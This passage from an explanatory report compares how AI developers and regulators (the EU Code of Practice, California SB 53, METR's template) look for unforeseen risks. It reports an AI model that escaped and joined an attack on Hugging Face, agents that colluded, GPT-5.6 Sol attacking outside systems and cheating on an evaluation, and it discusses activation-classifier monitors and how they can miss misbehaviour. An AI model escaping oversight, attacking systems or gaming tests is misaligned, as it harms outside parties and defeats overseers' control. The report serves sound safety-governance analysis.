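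Mowshowitz argues more broadly that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". This objection applies more strongly to the five tests than to the end of the workstream, because persuasion was already a listed category with defined levels, and OpenAI had tests for it. A developer that removes such a category loses the early measurements that would show how quickly the ability is growing.

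The workstream failed as a promise mainly because OpenAI described the result it wanted and not the work it would do. It could have promised, for example, that before each major release 20 outside testers from different professions would each spend ten hours with an unrestricted version of the model, with no assigned subject. It could then report the 200 hours of testing, the testers' backgrounds and what they found. Like the session sheets software testers use, this report would let readers check that the search had taken place even if it found nothing. OpenAI already pays outside experts to probe its models, so it would mostly need to write down and extend an existing practice.

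### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly inspired its five tests. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, had four: an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI made "measurable" a separate test, but Meta's plausibility test already required that Meta could define a threat scenario and simulate it. A risk that nobody could test would therefore have struggled to qualify under Meta's framework too.

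Google DeepMind's researchers set the "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* by working out how a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk field, then estimating the minimum ability it would need. This is threat-model-driven assessment, and it can cover a new field only when someone proposes one. In September 2025 the company added a level for models capable of harmful manipulation, meaning they could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list five months earlier. Both companies were equally familiar with the danger, so their lists differed because they judged a known risk differently, not because either had discovered a new one.

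In the 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic kept a separate list of abilities, such as cyber operations, that needed investigation but had no firm threshold yet. This resembles OpenAI's Research Categories. The companies' rules for approving changes differed. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI the chief executive approves changes and the board may reverse them, so its board, unlike Anthropic's, may not discuss every change.

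None of these arrangements lets an outside body add a category, whereas a drug regulator can add a required test. A new category costs a developer money and may delay its products, so the people deciding whether to add one have a reason to be slow. In a 2025 review for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues looked for internal checks on such decisions in 12 companies' frameworks. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies received no credit for involving internal auditors.

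### Grading the promises

SaferAI's review is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It scores each of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with the passage that supports it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

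The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best mark any competitor had earned on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For identifying risks, such a company would score 47%, compared with a median of 16%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

Copying one another would help companies less with unknown risks, where most scored near zero. The criterion is based on Campos and colleagues' call for open-ended red teaming, and a company scores well only if it commits in writing to a process for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks focus on risk categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and hacking, and define no process for identifying others.

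The researchers note that the grades measure written commitments rather than practice. The grades also show whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. These limits can make a grade too low or too high. OpenAI's experts have tried their own scenarios on unreleased models, but a company gets little credit for such work if its framework does not require it. OpenAI's 2023 promise of an unknown-unknowns workstream would probably have earned some credit, whether or not anyone did much searching.

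Written promises still matter, because a company can quietly stop doing something it never promised. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. OpenAI has a log, but it is not enough, since readers would have to compare the two versions to notice that the workstream was gone.

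Companies may also have become more reluctant to promise a search they cannot show they did, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

### After the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to reconsider its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites that attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had decided to rewrite the framework because it no longer suited the models the company was building.

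OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI already tracked hacking as a risk category, so a longer list of risks would not have prevented this. A safeguard used only when a company expects trouble does not help when the company underestimates a model.

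OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs called activation classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds roughly 20% to the computing required. When AISI's agents attacked outside systems in July, its staff took three days to notice. Because the new rule depends on a model's general capability rather than a test for a particular harm, it can apply to a model with abilities nobody has measured. But classifiers usually learn from examples of what they should detect, so they may miss misbehaviour unlike those examples.

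It is less clear who would now look for new categories of risk. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI had apparently not published a new framework by the start of December 2026. In the April 2025 version, the company had said that it expected to update the document before any model reached the "Critical" level. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and its post still linked to the April 2025 version. In a May document for regulators, it had also called the framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's formal commitments on unforeseen risks were therefore still a periodic review and a set of Research Categories, as they had been before the attack.

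OpenAI's newer documents go further than the framework but are not yet rules of the same kind. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear companies write. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for this.

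A safety case requires the developer to argue that training is safe, whereas the 2025 framework mostly requires action when a test shows danger. The argument can still omit a hazard that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI acknowledges that a rigorous case becomes harder to write with each new level of ability. OpenAI's guidelines also cover investigating incidents in which a model misbehaves. These investigations could work like the follow-up of drug reactions if the company uses the findings to change later tests.

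In November, Pachocki proposed limits that would not depend on a list of harms at all. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes the idea. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N positions, the logarithm of its perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and e⁻ᴸ is the typical probability it gave to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probabilities are 37% and 40%. A newer model at about 0.76, or 47%, began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.7, or 50%.

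He suggests that developers agree not to go below a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's 2023 framework similarly required the company to rerun its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Both tie caution to a general measure of progress, so neither requires anyone to have foreseen the danger.

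A perplexity score doesn't show which abilities a model has gained. Pachocki also lists several technical problems: developers use different test data, step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. A shared limit could make a company stop and examine a new model, but testers would still have to find out what the model could do.

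## The EU Code of Practice and the demand for tests outsiders can check

AI developers have mostly chosen which severe risks to test for, but in the European Union regulators now make part of that choice. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements.

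Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, co-chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

The chapter requires both threat-model-driven assessment and open-ended testing. Developers must also document their tests for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. Scripted tests are much easier to document than open-ended ones.

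### From a list of risks to a decision

Before releasing a model, a developer works through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks** (Measure 2.1). Four specified risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer also looks for others under five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
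2. **Write scenarios** (Measure 2.2). For each risk, the developer describes how the model could bring about the harm.
3. **Analyse each risk** (Commitment 3). The developer gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the path to harm in more detail and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Decide** (Commitment 4). The developer compares the results with criteria in its own framework, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
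5. **Report** (Commitment 7). The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report.

The EU Code of Practice calls threat modelling "risk modelling" because, according to its glossary, "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

For example, a company releasing a coding model has to assess cyber offence even if it thinks the model is harmless. The company could use the opening section's scenario, an attack on a hospital's patient records, and test the model on each step.

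The fixed part of the list limits a developer's freedom to drop a risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and three months later the Code required every signatory to assess harmful manipulation.

### Exploration inside each risk

Under Measure 3.2, a developer's tests must include open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, so this testing is mandatory for signatories. Few developers had promised anything similar when SaferAI graded their frameworks in 2025.

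However, the requirement is part of the analysis of each identified risk, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of that risk. A developer explores the model's use for hacking, then for making weapons, and so on. Testers exploring cyber offence might well notice a model breaking into a real website, but they would have little reason to notice GPT-4o imitating a user's voice.

The four specified risks in the European Commission's Code cover more than their names suggest, because the Code also lists possible sources of risk, including tendencies towards lawlessness and "colluding" with other AI models. A developer using that list in 2025 would have had a reason to test how agents cooperate, a year before OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face. But it would not have learned from the list to expect agents that risked failing their own tasks to help others.

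The Code's rules about testers further narrow the search for dangers. Evaluation teams need expertise in the risk they are assessing, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. In that time, a virologist can judge whether a laboratory procedure would work, but is unlikely to find a danger unrelated to biology.

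A finding that fits no listed risk can still be added to the list later. Developers compile the list from what they know about the model and similar models, including incidents, near misses and monitoring after release. But the assessment has no separate step for handling such a finding. The developer must identify risks again only if it finds a listed risk unacceptable or later has reason to think its assessment was materially wrong.

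Testers may have more freedom after release. Developers have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts for testing unreleased models, by contrast, require its written approval before assessors publish.

### What a Model Report can show

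Measure 4.1 requires developers to set measurable tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, for each of the four specified risks. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, includes a tier for hacking. A model reaches it if, half the time, it solves challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

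For any other risk, a developer may use different criteria if measurable tiers are unsuitable. This avoids a problem with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a risk cannot become a Tracked Category until somebody can measure it.

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how people performed on it. Developers can easily report this for a benchmark. They could also report most of it for an exploratory exercise, especially if the testers write charters, the short missions that software testers use to plan and record a session.

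| Item in the report | Biology question set | Open-ended testing |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer ran it | Number of questions and attempts | Testers' backgrounds, hours and access to the model |
| Tasks | The questions | The charters and a record of what testers tried |
| Scoring | Share of correct answers | How reviewers rated each finding |
| Human comparison | Experts' scores on the same questions | Whether people could do the same harmful thing with ordinary tools |
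| Random samples | Five answers | Five whole sessions, including any that found nothing |

The Code requires at least five random samples from each relevant test. A regulator could tell from five complete transcripts how hard the testers had tried, but would probably miss rare behaviour. In AISI's July 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outside systems in one of its 35 runs. Five random transcripts would have had a one-in-seven chance of including that run. A regulator would need about 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

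Developers must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. This requirement helps only if they have read the transcript and recognised its importance. The AI Office can ask for more random samples, which gives it some protection against developers who miss something important.

The Code's standard of reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions and get consistent results. This is harder to achieve with open-ended exploration, because a second team would probably take a different path. A developer can still make parts of the work repeatable by rerunning a finding on fresh prompts to see how often it recurs, and by measuring the team's detection rate on models with planted behaviours.

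In an invented example, a Model Report states that 20 testers spent 200 hours with an unrestricted model and found nothing serious, and that the same team, given the same time, found six of ten behaviours planted in other models. The measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. If the chance of a similar flaw was 20% before testing, finding nothing lowers it to about 9%. Planted flaws may differ from natural ones, but the AI Office could check this claim, whereas it could do little with a statement that the company had "explored the model extensively".

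### Fines for broken promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves more of the content to companies. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. One maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the publicity would probably cost the company more.

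This gives companies a reason to promise only what they can show they have done. A company that promises to run a specific benchmark on every major model can easily keep the promise and publish the score as proof. If it promises 200 hours of open-ended testing by 20 outsiders and three drop out, it has broken its framework. Under SB 53, missing one of the monthly reports OpenAI promised in 2023 might have been a violation.

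A vague promise is also safe, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to search for new risks "as appropriate". The legal risk is therefore greatest for promises that are specific enough to check and demanding enough that a company might break them. These are the promises that would make companies accountable for exploration. Companies can also avoid this risk by leaving exploration out of the framework and doing it voluntarily, as OpenAI does with much of its expert probing.

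There is still a good argument for the fine. Before SB 53, a company could make an impressive promise and quietly ignore it. A shorter list of promises a company has to keep may protect the public better than a longer list it can abandon.

European law creates a different incentive, because a company cannot reduce its duties under the AI Act by promising less. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that omits open-ended testing from its own framework still departs from the Code.

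The Code does not define open-ended testing or specify how much is enough, beyond general standards such as using state-of-the-art methods. The AI Office would have to decide what amount was reasonable before it could fault a company for exploring too little. It can investigate, because developers must keep detailed descriptions of their tests, including results and strategies, for ten years after release and provide them on request.

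### Arguments for and against checkable tests

Checkable tests make results easier to compare. Signatories report on the same four risks and have to compare a model's scores with those of its other versions, so a regulator can see whether a company's models are becoming more dangerous. Comparing companies is harder because each designs its own tests and sets its own tiers.

Setting a pass mark in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the Cambridge laboratory trial for a similar reason. Under the Code, a developer can still change its tiers as a model approaches them, but it must log and explain the change. It must also report all results relevant to a risk and state the conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold.

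A company can explain away exploratory findings more easily than results from a test with a fixed scoring rule. Staff can dismiss an alarming transcript as the product of a strange prompt or argue that the model was only playing a role, and sometimes they will be right. A fixed scoring rule settles some of these arguments before anyone knows the result, but a model's behavior can make even a careful rule hard to apply, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

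The main objection is that companies may choose tests because they are easy to audit. In the opening example, targeted tests and undirected probing together found about 7.4 of a model's ten dangerous abilities. If the developer cut the probing and spent the money on perfecting the targeted tests, it could find at most the seven abilities on its list, yet its report would look better because every listed test would be flawless.

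The Code relies on easily checked scores to decide when a company needs less scrutiny. A developer can skip outside evaluators for a model that scores no higher on light benchmarks than an earlier model with acceptable risks, provided the developer also foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but a model could score no higher than the earlier one and still have a new tendency to attack outside systems. If the developer hadn't noticed that tendency, the exemption would exclude some of the people most likely to find it.

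Reporting duties can also put a developer at a disadvantage for testing thoroughly. A developer that explores widely and finds a new danger has to assess it, report it and perhaps delay the release, while one that explores for an afternoon and finds nothing can go ahead. Both can say they have done open-ended testing, so the AI Office has to ask how hard each one searched as well as what it found.

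These objections are strongest when a regulator checks only scores. Regulators can also audit the effort behind a search, as software test managers do with session sheets, and ask for a measured detection rate. Both add work to exploration, and measuring a detection rate requires models with planted flaws, which take skill to build. Even so, exploration is hard to audit partly because developers have recorded so little about it.

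### Two frameworks written for these rules

METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, shows how a company might write exploration into its framework. The first edition, from April 2025, followed the third draft of the Code, which came out on 11 March. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on third draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code*, that draft's testing rules already covered "unintended behaviours".

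The edition has a chapter on exploratory research and open-ended red teaming. Developers who adopt it commit to looking for unanticipated abilities and possible new routes to severe harm. They involve outsiders from universities, security research, civil society and affected communities, and let them explore freely. The developers then use the findings in their risk assessment and later tests, share them with the authorities where appropriate, and describe them in the Model Report.

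METR also offers a sensible answer to the problem of rigour. A developer may run exploratory tests to a lower standard on four conditions:

- It marks the tests clearly as preliminary.
- It does not use the results as the only basis for deciding that a risk is acceptable.
- It uses the findings to design more rigorous tests.
- It explains the limitations in the Model Report.

This is a hybrid pipeline. The second condition stops a company from treating a weak null result as proof of safety. The final Code relaxes its standards only for lighter checks between full assessments, so open-ended testing within a full assessment must meet the same standard as the rest of that assessment.

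Like OpenAI's 2023 promise, the chapter doesn't specify a number of testers or hours, so a company could adopt it word for word and do very little testing. But it does require companies to include the results in the Model Report, which OpenAI's promise did not, and a regulator could notice an empty entry there.

METR revised the template in August and November 2025, after the Commission published the final Code. The exploratory chapter is missing from the contents of both editions. The August summary still lists open-ended testing among the methods, but the November summary, which also takes account of SB 53, does not. These changes do not show that METR dropped the idea, since both editions keep a section on choosing suitable tests and METR says the template follows the rules rather than its own view of an ideal framework. But a company skimming the November edition for its main duties would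 be less likely to notice open-ended testing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer one the company maintains under the European Code. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

The document commits OpenAI to scripted tests. Before release, models undergo "a suite of scalable evaluations" with performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance. Other tests check for threats that its threat modelling has identified. Expert red teaming is among the additional evidence that OpenAI considers when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. The document does not commit OpenAI to open-ended testing, although the company's full European framework may.

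| | METR's first template | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Four risks, with scenarios | The same four risks, with threat models |
| Search for unlisted risks | A chapter on exploration and open-ended red teaming | Research, expert advice and monitoring, with no commitment to open-ended tests |
| Role of red teaming | Finding new risks as well as checking known ones | Supporting evidence about thresholds |
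| Hours or number of testers | None | None |
| Exploratory results in the Model Report | Required | Not mentioned |

The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because METR did not have to carry out the template it wrote. OpenAI has to follow every commitment in its document or risk a fine, and much of the wording gives it discretion. For example, it "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments. Its safety staff can propose changes to the document, and its legal department oversees them and decides which are necessary.

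OpenAI does acknowledge the limits of its tests. It treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, in line with Barnett and Thiergart's argument. It has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out.

The Code's required list of risks led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation among the four risks in its public document, a year after it removed persuasion from its other framework. But the document has no tiers or test for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, so OpenAI's full framework would have to include them to follow the Code as written.
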